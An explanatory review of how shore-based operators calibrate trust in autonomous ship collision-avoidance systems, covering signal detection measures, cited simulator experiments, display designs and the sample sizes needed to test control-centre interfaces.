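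Trust can also be right on average but change only a little when the system's ability changes a lot. Lee and See call this poor "resolution", meaning that a person's trust doesn't distinguish precisely between levels of ability. An operator might trust the ship almost as much in fog as on a clear day, although its cameras are nearly useless in fog.

Operators' trust should also be specific to each function. A system may choose sound manoeuvres for every ship it tracks and still be bad at detecting kayaks. An operator who trusts the system as a whole has no reason to check the water for undetected craft more carefully than they check the planned turn.

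### Agreeing 97% of the time

Suppose a system proposes a manoeuvre in each of 200 encounters and is right 190 times. An operator who accepts 98% of the good proposals (about 186) and 80% of the bad ones (8) catches only 2 of the 10 failures. Yet their overall acceptance rate is 97%, which looks like a sensible response to a system that is right 95% of the time.

The table compares this operator with four others.

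| Operator | Good proposals accepted (of 190) | Bad proposals accepted (of 10) | Agreement | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one described | 186 | 8 | 97% | 2 |
| Rejects six good proposals and no bad ones | 184 | 10 | 97% | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 190 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Accepts 95% at random | 180.5 on average | 9.5 on average | 95% | 0.5 on average |
| Checks carefully | 186 | 2 | 94% | 8 |

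The operator who accepts proposals at random and the one who catches eight failures differ by only one point in agreement. The random operator's agreement matches the system's reliability exactly, so a control centre can't use that match as its target. Average agreement mostly reflects how operators respond to good proposals, because there are 19 times as many of them as bad ones.

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people distinguish signals from noise, gives a better measure:

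$$d' = z(\text{share of good proposals accepted}) - z(\text{share of bad proposals accepted})$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The operator in the example scores 2.05 − 0.84 = 1.2, the careful operator scores 2.9 and the random one scores 0.

The measure also shows why making operators more suspicious is not enough. If the operator in the example became suspicious enough to catch eight failures, but no better at telling good proposals from bad, they would also reject about 68 good ones. A remote operator with six ships could not work like that for long. Operators need better information about which proposals to doubt.

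An average trust score hides the same problem. Suppose 40 of the 200 encounters took place in poor visibility and included eight of the failures. The system was then right 80% of the time in poor visibility and 99% of the time otherwise. An operator who gave it 95 out of 100 in all conditions would be right on average but 15 points too trusting in poor visibility. A detector's confidence scores can also be accurate on average but too high in poor visibility.

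### Asking people and watching what they do

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, on a numerical scale that has no fixed relation to the system's reliability. In the 56-student experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, those who saw the aid's confidence rated their trust at 7.2 out of 10 on average, and those who did not rated it at 8.1. The aid was right on 75% of its recommended turns. A rating of 7.2 is close to that figure but does not show that trust was well calibrated, because the scale ran from "Not at all" to "Always" and a student who chose 7 did not necessarily mean 70%.

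Researchers measure reliance by counting how often people follow the advice. This avoids the problem of the scale but shows less about why they follow it, so a simulator should also record what each operator looked at before accepting the advice.

In Pharmer and colleagues' experiments, students' trust ratings correlated only moderately with how often they followed the aid. The correlation was 0.45 in one experiment, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the other, so differences in trust accounted for between 20% and 45% of the variance in reliance. A meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which Pharmer and colleagues cite, found no significant correlation between trust and dependence across individuals, and found that changes in the automation's reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence.

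People who seem inclined to trust automation may supervise it better. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%. A control centre that used such a scale to select sceptical operators might therefore choose people who detect fewer failures.

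### Students and an imperfect aid

*When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) first reported the experiment in which displayed confidence did not make the students' manoeuvres safer. The fuller account from 2025 also compares the students' behaviour on problems of different difficulty. A problem was harder when the passing distances after a left turn and a right turn were more similar.

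| Difficulty | Aid's turn advice was right | Students followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Low (9 problems) | 100% | 81% |
| Medium (11 problems) | 73% | 73% |
| High (12 problems) | 59% | 64% |

Overall, the students followed about 74% of the recommended turns, almost exactly the share that were right. But they rejected a fifth of the advice on the easiest problems, where the aid was always right, and followed wrong advice 57% of the time. Their *d′*, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was only about 0.5. Their reliance showed the coarse response that Lee and See describe, falling by only 16 points from the easiest to the hardest problems while the aid's accuracy fell by 41.

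Pharmer and colleagues expected students to depend more on the aid when problems were harder, but the students depended on it less. The researchers think this happened because students received a score after each encounter, noticed that the aid failed more often on hard problems, and lost trust in it. That explanation is plausible, but the students rated their trust only once, at the end of the session, so the experiment does not show that their trust fell on the hard problems.

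An average can also make over-reliance look like distrust. *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) tested an earlier version of the aid. According to the 2025 paper, participants followed 85% of the aid's wrong advice, although they followed its advice only 71% of the time overall and it was 87% reliable. A trainer who saw only the overall rate might have thought they trusted the aid too little and encouraged them to accept more of its advice.

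In both groups of the confidence experiment, following the aid more often was also associated with greater passing distances. This is unsurprising when most of the advice is good, but it means that people can score well on a test with few failures by accepting everything. In the 200-encounter example, an operator who accepts every proposal makes 190 right decisions, while one who catches two failures but rejects four good turns makes 188. The second operator's supervision is worthwhile only if missing a failure does at least twice as much harm as rejecting a good turn. At sea it usually would, but a score that counts all right decisions equally does not reflect this.

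### Seafarers watching a ship give way

*Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examines how seafarers' trust changes during a single encounter. Twenty-six people, including captains, officers and pilots, watched a simulated bulk carrier avoid a container ship approaching from starboard. They believed the bulk carrier was autonomous, but an experienced ship operator was secretly steering it according to a script.

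In each run, the ship turned to starboard early, at the usual time or at the last feasible moment, or it turned to port at the usual time. It never collided. After each run, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they had trusted the ship at five stages, from the start of the voyage to the end of the manoeuvre.

Trust rose slightly during normal sailing, fell when the ship chose its manoeuvre, stayed low while the ship turned, and partly recovered afterwards. These changes were small, with average ratings for all five stages between 3.6 and 3.9. Trust was significantly lower for the turn to port than for the turn to starboard made at the same time. Song and colleagues conclude that acting too early or too late also reduces trust, but they report no other significant difference between individual conditions.

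The differences between people were larger than the effects of the ship's behaviour. The conditions, stages and participants' backgrounds together explained 34% of the variation in trust, and adding each person's general tendency raised this to 77%. Participants with less than five years' experience had consistently high trust, while those with more than eight years started lower. The less experienced group had only about five people, so the results are weak evidence of how junior operators will behave, but they give better support for examining each operator's results separately.

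Song and colleagues then built a Bayesian network, a probability model in which trust at each stage depends on trust at the stage before. It gave a 33% probability of low trust while the ship was turning to port. The probability of high trust was highest, at 28%, for a starboard turn at the usual time. The model could help designers identify when an operator is most likely to become doubtful. But its probabilities come largely from the same 26 people's ratings, so comparing the model with those ratings does not test it.

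The experiment can't show whether anyone's trust was calibrated. The ship never failed to avoid a collision, and participants could not take over, so there were no failures to catch and no reliance to measure. The fall in trust during the turn to port was reasonable because the ship crossed ahead of a vessel it should have avoided. The fall during a well-timed turn to starboard could have been needless doubt or healthy attention. Participants also rated all five stages from memory, which may partly explain the 0.90 correlation between their ratings for choosing the manoeuvre and carrying it out.

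Other recent work with seafarers does not settle how well operators' trust matches the system's reliability. The transparency experiments measured awareness and performance more directly than trust calibration. In the study of contrastive explanations, four officers accepted or declined manoeuvres, but there was no control group. In the sea trial for *Foundation models on the bridge*, five people took over from a real autonomous vessel while imagining they were a captain responsible for ten ferries. They discussed trust in interviews, but five interviews can't establish how often people accept a bad manoeuvre.

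A project listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, will study how operators detect and respond to faulty automation decisions. The project's description calls evidence from shipping "scarce", particularly for real-time, high-risk situations, which seems fair.

### What a display could change

The most direct remedy for coarse trust is to show how reliable the system has been in the present conditions. In the 200-encounter example, an operator who reads "wrong in 8 of 40 encounters in this visibility" has more reason to check the turn than one who reads "95% reliable". A percentage did not help the students in Pharmer and colleagues' experiment, but the percentage was poorly calibrated and the students could learn from their scores. A remote operator gets no score after each turn, so a well-calibrated figure might help more at sea than the percentage did in the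 experiment.

Pharmer and colleagues also cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, in which transparency generally made people working with automation more accurate and more dependent on it. Greater dependence is good for calibration only if it is mainly dependence on good advice, so researchers need to report acceptance of good and bad proposals separately, as Pharmer and colleagues did.

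Unlike a reliability figure, a warning near the edge of the system's design limits doesn't depend on the operator remembering to look at it. In the example, a warning for poor visibility would appear in 40 encounters, a fifth of the total, and cover eight of the ten failures, so the operator could concentrate on those encounters. But four out of five warnings would accompany a good manoeuvre, and an operator who treated each one as an alarm would soon learn to ignore them. A warning that reads "Visibility near limit: check the turn" would be more accurate than "System unreliable".

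Designers can give such a warning only if they know where the system's limits are. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a simplified collision avoidance system with a known limit. When several ships pose a threat, it handles them in order of priority and cannot account for all of them at once. A display for that system could warn the operator whenever a second ship posed a threat, even in perfect visibility. An operator who had seen the system handle hundreds of single ships well would otherwise have little reason to expect problems with two.

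A control centre could also show operators the system's past failures. Lee and See list the automation's current and past performance among the main bases of trust, along with how it works and what its designers intended it for. One operator may see very few failures, so the centre should collect them from every ship with the same software. Each case should include the conditions and the sign that something was wrong. An entry such as "Turned late for a fishing boat in heavy rain" helps an operator decide when to check the system. A list of accidents without such details might only make operators distrust the system in all conditions.

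The experiments support this remedy only indirectly. Telling students which criteria the aid used seemed to help them reject its wrong advice, but neither Pharmer's nor Song's group tested a record of past failures. Such a record could also mislead operators after a software update, because the update may have fixed the old fault and introduced a new one.

The most demanding remedy is to make operators commit to a judgement before they see the software's proposal. The screen would show the traffic, and the operator would choose whether the ship should hold course, turn to port or turn to starboard. An operator who has already chosen starboard is likely to notice when the software proposes port, whereas one who sees the proposal first may look only for reasons to agree with it.

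Suppose an operator working alone chooses correctly 85% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Over all 200 encounters, they would disagree with the system about 37 times and be right in eight or nine of them. If the display asked for a judgement only in the 40 poor-visibility encounters, they would disagree about 12 times and be right in seven. Combining a warning with a prior judgement in this way seems the best use of the operator's time.

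This approach still needs testing with navigators, and its assumption that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the software's is optimistic. If the radar has missed a boat, both will choose a manoeuvre that doesn't account for it. An operator who has just switched over from another ship also has little time to answer the question. The software should therefore keep its safe plan ready while the operator answers, and stop waiting if the answer takes too long.

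### Long watches without a failure

These remedies depend on the operator paying attention. Months of good manoeuvres may wear that attention down, and a reliability figure doesn't help someone who has stopped reading it. If the system fails in one encounter in 1,000 and an operator supervises ten encounters per shift, they would see one failure in about 100 shifts. The students in Pharmer and colleagues' study faced eight failures in a 45-minute session and still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

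The objection is strong against displays that an operator has to watch continuously. It is weaker against a display that alerts the operator when conditions change, because the operator does not have to notice the change first. Asking for a judgement also gives the operator something to do. Neither the alert nor the request helps when the software fails without detecting anything unusual. For that case, the centre needs a separate alarm, such as a simple closest point of approach (CPA) check that does not depend on the planner and, if possible, uses a different sensor. Shorter watches and fewer ships per operator would also help.

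A centre could also insert simulated bad proposals into ordinary shifts. At one per shift, an operator would face about 200 a year, compared with two real ones. This would give operators practice and show how many bad proposals each of them catches. The test ship would have to be entirely simulated, so that no answer could steer a real vessel, and the exercise should stop as soon as a real ship needs attention. Operators might learn to recognise the tests, though, or start rejecting good proposals because bad ones had become more common. The results may also overstate how well they supervise when there are no tests.

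### Reliability that nobody has measured

Trust can match a system's reliability only if someone knows how reliable the system is. In the example, the system failed in 5% of 200 encounters, but that is a small sample, and the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%. The figure for poor visibility is even less certain. Eight failures in 40 encounters are compatible with a system that is right anywhere from 64% to 91% of the time, so either an operator who expected it to be right 70% of the time or one who expected 90% could be well calibrated.

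A ship ready for service should fail much less often, which makes its failure rate harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, a supplier needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If one encounter in 20 takes place in fog, the supplier needs about 60,000 encounters in total to establish the same rate for fog. One ship with five encounters a day would take 33 years to reach that total. A fleet of 100 could do it in four months if all the ships ran the same software and nobody updated it in the meantime.

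Simulation is faster, but the choice of scenarios limits what the results can show. The stress test in the co-simulation study searches for movements of two other ships that lead to a collision. If it finds 50 such cases, designers learn where the system is weak, but not how often those situations will occur at sea. To estimate a failure rate, they would need to know how common each kind of encounter is.

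Records from ships in service have gaps too, because they don't show how a rejected proposal would have turned out. They may also list an encounter as a success when the operator accepted a bad proposal and the other ship moved out of the way. The centre could reduce this bias by having navigators review a random sample of encounters, including those that ended without trouble.

The reviewers would then have to agree on what counts as a failure. In Pharmer and colleagues' experiment, advice was wrong if the opposite turn scored better on a combination of passing distance, efficiency and compliance with the rules. Yet students who followed the wrong advice passed the other ship at more than twice the distance of those who rejected it, which casts doubt on whether accepting such advice was always a dangerous mistake. At sea, the software's designer might consider a pass at 0.7 miles a success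 while the company's captain considers it a failure.

A display could show "8 unsafe passes in 40 encounters, visibility under 2 miles" instead of "80% reliable", and give the distance that counted as unsafe. The operator could then see how little evidence there was, and whether they would have chosen the same distance.

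## Testing control-centre interfaces in simulators

Failures are rare on a reliable ship, so it could take years at sea to learn how well operators respond to them. In a simulator, researchers can produce a failure whenever they need one and give every operator the same one. They can also test two displays in identical traffic.

### From a ship's bridge to a control centre

A full-mission simulator is a full replica of a ship's bridge, with working consoles, a radar, an electronic chart display (ECDIS) and a view of the sea projected outside the windows. A mathematical model calculates how the ship responds to the rudder, engines, wind and current, while an instructor controls the other traffic. Nautical schools use these simulators for training, and much of the research on autonomous ships is done in them.

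A ship simulator's projected view is wider, sharper and less delayed than anything a camera could send ashore, so a simulator used to test a remote operation centre has to degrade the operator's view realistically. It also needs an autonomous system that can fail.

| Feature of a real centre | What the simulator has to add | What the test would otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera pictures | A limited field of view, glare and compression | Small boats that are visible from a bridge but not on video |
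| Delay | Separate, varying delays for video and instrument readings | Labels that slide off the ships they belong to |
| Lost links | Unannounced gaps and outages | Whether the operator notices that a picture is old |
| Several ships | Events on ships the operator is not looking at | The time it takes to return to a ship and understand its situation |
| Automation | Missed objects, bad tracks, poor plans and faults during a turn | Whether the operator catches a failure |

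Simulator tests in which the automation fails matter most for judging displays. *Command and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, a paper from the MUNIN project, warns that a stressed operator may be unable to diagnose a sudden failure in time if the system's reasoning is hidden. A test in which the automation always works can't show whether a better display would help the operator diagnose such a failure.

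Realistic detection failures are hard to produce in a simulator, because a simulated sea that convinces a navigator may not be realistic enough for a camera detector. *Assessing autonomous ship navigation using bridge simulators enhanced by cycle-consistent adversarial networks* proposes a neural network that makes the simulator's pictures look more like real ones. The detector runs on the converted pictures and its results go back into the simulator, so the operator sees the kinds of mistakes a real detector might make. However, the conversion itself could remove a small boat or add one that isn't there. Researchers can avoid this by scripting the failure, such as having the system miss a particular kayak, but then they test only failures they have thought of.

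### One experiment from start to finish

A Norwegian simulator experiment on supervised navigation had seven participants, all second-year deck officers who were used to simulators but had never worked with an autonomous system. They were apparently the same students who had trouble reading the suggested routes in the pilot study by Madsen, so the results of the two studies should not count as independent evidence.

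The researchers chose eight traffic situations from records of 1,010 ferry crossings in Storfjorden, a Norwegian fjord. The supervised ship was an 80-metre container ship. For each situation, they drew the manoeuvre that the "autonomous" system would propose, and made some dangerous or poor. Three experts independently judged whether an operator should intervene. The method excludes any situation on which the experts disagree, so every run has a correct answer, but this also removes the ambiguous encounters in which an operator might most need help.

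Each participant faced all eight situations in random order. As in the pilot, an alert called them to the bridge, where a chart showed the proposed detour. They had one to two minutes before the ship acted. The researchers recorded the time of any intervention and interviewed the participants afterwards.

The analysis counts correct interventions (TP), needless ones (FP), cases in which the participant rightly left the ship alone (TN), and necessary interventions that were late or never came (FN). Two proportions summarise the result:

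$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

Judging by the published counts, four of the eight situations needed an intervention, and the group intervened in 28 of its 56 runs, as often as the experts thought necessary. But at least seven of those interventions were unnecessary, and an equal number of necessary ones were late or missing. One participant intervened only twice. Another intervened in seven of the eight situations and caught every failure, but recognised only one of the four good plans.

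Participants' responses also differed greatly between situations. In one, all seven correctly intervened. In another, five intervened although the plan was good, and two of them brought their ship too close to another vessel. These two didn't realise this, and said in the interviews that their awareness and actions had been adequate. Across the experiment, how well participants thought they understood the system had no clear relation to how accurately they intervened.

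Several participants intervened needlessly because they wanted to start the planned manoeuvre sooner. The quickest intervention came after 15 seconds. A "carry out now" button, which Porathe's alarm display includes, would have let them start the manoeuvre early without taking control. It would also have given the researchers a more accurate measure of disagreement with the plan.

To compare interfaces, the researchers suggest adding a second display that marks which ships the system has taken into account. In some runs, the system would overlook a ship, and participants who saw the marks should notice the omission more easily. No participant should face the same situation with both displays, because they would remember the answer. Half could use the new display in situations 1 to 4 and the old one in 5 to 8, and the other half could do the reverse. All participants would need to practise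 with both displays first, or the researchers might measure unfamiliarity instead of the effect of the marks.

### What the usual measures miss

To test situation awareness with SAGAT, researchers freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask participants questions. In the crossing encounter, they could ask where the other ship is, which ship gives way and what own ship will do next. They compare the answers with what was true in the simulation at that moment, so the score does not depend on how aware participants think they were.

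SAGAT freezes the simulation, blanks the screen and asks operators what they remember. An operator with six ships may sensibly leave most details on the display and look them up when needed, and so could score badly while supervising well. The questions can also change how operators behave, since one who is asked about undetected boats in the first freeze will look for them from then on. A freeze at the moment of failure would interrupt the response researchers want to see.

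NASA-TLX measures workload through ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The simplest score is the average of the six. An operator who rates them 80, 10, 70, 20, 50 and 10 out of 100 scores 40, the same as one who rates all six at 40, despite being under far more mental strain and time pressure. A single rating at the end of a session also combines quiet and frantic periods, such as a calm half-hour and a busy two minutes. An operator who never noticed a simulated failure may report that the session was easy.

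Eye tracking records where people look and for how long. It can show that an operator never opened the camera view, or spent ten seconds searching for the planned turn, but not what the operator noticed. In a simulation with 32 people supervising an autonomous ferry, a gorilla appeared among the passengers. Sixteen did not report it, although 12 of those 16 had looked directly at it. People who supervised three vessels were more likely to miss it than those who supervised one.

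Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) notes that most experiments on it use laboratory tasks with little connection to real work. The paper also describes medical cases in which professionals overlooked findings on scans or left guidewires inside patients after surgery. These cases suggest that the effect seen in the gorilla experiment also occurs outside the laboratory, but they don't show how often a remote operator would overlook a kayak.

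Performance measures, such as reaction time and passing distance, are closest to what matters at sea, but they need interpretation because a fast response can be wrong. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, a 2025 review by Saghafian, Park and colleagues, describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which one operator managed two remotely controlled ships. Experienced operators reported a lower workload than novices but took longer, apparently because they were more cautious, so a test that scored only speed would have ranked them lower.

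An operator can make a bad decision and still record a good passing distance if the other ship moves out of the way. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining questionnaires with behavioural and physiological measurements, and registering the analysis in advance. Registration makes it harder to pick out chance results from a dozen measures afterwards.

### Trials of whole control centres

MUNIN carried out some of the earliest trials of a shore centre as a complete workplace. Four master mariners and a ship's engineer worked through scenarios in which they monitored and controlled uncrewed ships. According to Saghafian and colleagues' summary, Man and colleagues' 2018 study of monitoring six cargo ships remotely found that conventional radar, ECDIS and cameras did not transfer well to the shore. Without changes for remote use, these tools reduced awareness, slowed decisions and made people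 more inclined to rely on the automation. Participants had trouble verifying information, and without specific regulations they disagreed about what was safe.

A trial with five people is good at uncovering common problems. If a screen would confuse 30% of operators, there is an 83% chance that it will confuse at least one of the five. If it would confuse only 5%, the chance falls to 23%. MUNIN's trials are therefore good evidence that copying a ship's bridge ashore causes difficulties, but they can't show how often those difficulties would lead to a mistake.

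NTNU built its Shore Control Lab as a flexible place to test control-centre interfaces. *NTNU Shore Control Lab* (Alsos, Veitch and colleagues, 2022) presents the lab as a response to operators moving from ships to centres ashore. The doctoral thesis *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023) describes it as a full-scale prototype of a control centre. Researchers there can change the screens, desk and operator's role together, which is difficult in a simulator built to resemble one ship's bridge.

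The thesis includes an experiment published as Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. Thirty-two people, either gamers or navigators, supervised simulated vessels. Participants' background was one of five conditions, and the researchers randomly varied the other four.

| Factor | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
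| Background | Gamer or navigator | Neither group did better overall |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Vessels | One or three | Performance was worse with three |
| Time to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Performance was worse with 20 |
| Decision support | Available or not | Performance was worse without it |

Each person first dealt with a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and gave them control. They then had to detect another event themselves and take over. Testing both is valuable because many experiments test only failures that the system announces. But the handover always came first, so any difference in results between the two could partly reflect practice or the expectation that something else would go wrong.

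The finding about decision support shows that help with a decision can matter when time is short, although it does not identify which part of the display helped. The gorilla experiment had the same number of participants and varied the same factors (background, monitoring time and number of vessels), so both results probably come from the same sessions with the same people.

In a simulator experiment, 22 people supervised dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses thrusters to hold a vessel in place. A tool that pointed out what had changed helped them recover their awareness after an interruption, but it unexpectedly increased their workload when they had not been interrupted. A control centre could therefore show a summary of changes when an operator switches to a ship, then remove it once they have caught up.

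Nineteen Swedish navigators sailed three traffic scenarios with and without a system that suggested changes of course and speed. They saw it mainly as an advisory tool that showed how traffic could develop. The results suggest how navigators might use a projection, but these navigators were still navigating the ship themselves. Someone supervising three ships might take the same suggestion as a reason to stop checking the traffic.

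Few papers in the wider literature are empirical studies of remote centres. Zhang and colleagues identified 100 studies on transparency and related subjects in autonomous shipping. Saghafian and colleagues looked for empirical research that applied human factors or human-centred design, and found eight studies. Only about half of those are directly about remote centres. Others cover pilots' equipment, vessel traffic services and communication with nearby ships.

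Most of the gaps that recur in the review concern how parts of the work affect each other. Researchers know little about how workload and trust change over time, how many ships one person can supervise, or how much information a display can show before the operator becomes passive. Four of the eight studies concentrate on the individual operator and only one on the wider organisation. A display that passes all the usual tests with one operator could still fail when a colleague takes over two of that operator's ships during an emergency.

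### What the sample sizes allow

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. In a paired comparison, each person uses both displays, and the size of the effect, *d*, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If a new display raises awareness by 8 points on average, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 16, *d* is 0.5, conventionally a medium effect. The number of people needed is roughly

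$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

which gives 31 for *d* = 0.5, or 34 after a correction for small samples. The table gives the requirements for other questions, with the usual 5% significance level.

| What the researchers want to find | People needed |
|---|---|
| A medium effect, with each person using both displays | 34 |
| A medium effect, with a separate group for each display | 128 |
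| A small effect (*d* = 0.2), with each person using both displays | 199 |
| A fall in missed failures from 20% to 10%, with separate groups and one failure per person | About 400 |

By this standard, the study of 19 Swedish navigators could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The comparison of 16 gamers with 16 navigators by Veitch and colleagues would have only about a 28% chance of detecting a medium difference. Their finding that neither group excelled is therefore weak grounds for hiring people without sea experience. The results for vessels, time and decision support are more informative, because those differences were large enough to detect in a small sample.

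Giving each participant more runs doesn't fully make up for having few participants. The Norwegian experiment had 56 runs, eight per participant, but someone who distrusts the system will probably intervene too often in all eight. Individual scores are also very uncertain. The participant who caught all four failures could have a true success rate as low as 40%.

Rare mistakes are the hardest to rule out. If *n* operators each face one failure and all of them catch it, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

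$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 34 operators, this gives the 8% mentioned earlier. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 operators without a single miss.

Only the first failure in a simulator study surprises an operator, who then knows that the researchers have planted failures and looks for more. Giving each operator several failures therefore doesn't reduce the number of operators needed to study surprise. A comparison of two displays in routine encounters may need only 34 people, because each person can use both. Comparing how the displays help with an unexpected failure requires a separate group for each display, which raises the number into the hundreds.

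### Long watches, experienced officers and surprises

The longer monitoring period in Veitch and colleagues' experiment was 30 minutes, which was enough to affect boredom, but a working shift lasts many times longer. Testing 34 operators, each on an eight-hour watch with one failure near the end, would take 272 hours, or almost seven weeks of full-time use of a single workstation. A full-mission simulator is too expensive to use for that long. A plain desk with realistic screens would probably be enough, since the experiment would test whether operators still notice the failure, not how well they handle the ship.

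Testing with students is cheaper than taking officers off their ships, but the choice of participants could change which display appears to work best. Students may need an explanation that an experienced officer finds slow to read. Experienced officers bring habits from the bridge that may not suit supervision. Nobody has decades of experience supervising six autonomous ships, so the most relevant participants are likely to be navigators who have also trained for several weeks on the interface. Researchers should report these navigators' results separately from those of students.

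Unexpected failures are a more basic problem. Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022), in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, argue that if an autonomous ship can't bring itself to a safe state, its engineers must have overlooked or misunderstood the hazard. The operator will then face a situation the display wasn't designed for. Asplund and Ulfvengren interviewed Swedish maritime operators, who thought aloud about such emergencies, and recommend scenarios with more flexibility and less emphasis on realism.

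They go too far in treating every such emergency as unforeseen. Engineers may know that a fire could disable both engines of an uncrewed ship but have no automatic remedy for it. The recommendation is still a good one, because in a tightly scripted scenario the simulation may be unable to respond when an operator asks for a tug or calls a nearby ship, even though that call might be the best decision available.

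More flexibility makes the runs harder to compare. A reasonable compromise would be to start every run with the same failure and have an instructor play the tug master, the traffic service and the other ships according to agreed rules. Experts who do not know which display the operator used could then judge the recordings. The test would give fewer precise timings, but it could show whether the interface helps people find a response its designers did not plan.

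### What operating experience adds

Work at sea and ashore shows how people use a display when no researcher is watching. Before *Ovit* ran aground, similar command names confused the operator at Dover. A usability test might have found this problem, but only if it had included someone trying to silence an alarm while talking on the radio.

Pilots already use portable units that can draw a ship's predicted path over the next few minutes, a display similar to an autonomous ship's projected track. In Westin and Lundberg's survey of 69 Swedish pilots, summarised by Saghafian and colleagues, pilots used this predictor often and valued it. Many had taught themselves to use it, and they had difficulty recognising sensor errors and understanding how the prediction worked. Younger or less experienced pilots tended to trust and use it more.

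These are the pilots' own accounts, so they don't show how often a wrong prediction misled anyone. They suggest that a projection can become popular before its users know when to doubt it. A control centre should therefore include faulty projections in training, such as one drawn from a wrong heading, so operators can see what the fault looks like.

*Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (Lynch, 2025) compares the failed landing of an uncrewed aircraft with what its designers had expected. Lynch also interviewed operators of uncrewed vessels and analysed the steps of a remote survey to predict where the interface could lead people into error. This approach can find likely mistakes before a centre opens. A crew landing an aircraft has much less time to react than the operators of most ships, so lessons from the landing about confusing indications apply better to ships than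 lessons about timing.

The time an operator needs to take control of a ship safely is uncertain. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues use expert judgement to study it for ocean-going merchant ships in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*. Such estimates help in choosing which time limits to test. Researchers could then measure in a simulator whether operators can manage within those limits, and check at a working centre whether real alarms leave that much time.

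A centre needs a random sample of ordinary encounters to measure the system's reliability, and the same sample would show when a display confused an operator without causing an incident. For each encounter, the centre would have to record the screen as the operator saw it, the age of the data, every command and the ship's actual track. It should also record the screens for the rest of the fleet, since an operator may have missed an alarm on one ship because of an event on another.

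Researchers could use those recordings to turn a near miss into a simulator scenario. One group of operators would use the original display and another a corrected one, and neither group would know what had happened at sea. If some operators in both groups responded badly, the centre would have reason to look for causes other than the display, perhaps the number of ships each person was supervising.
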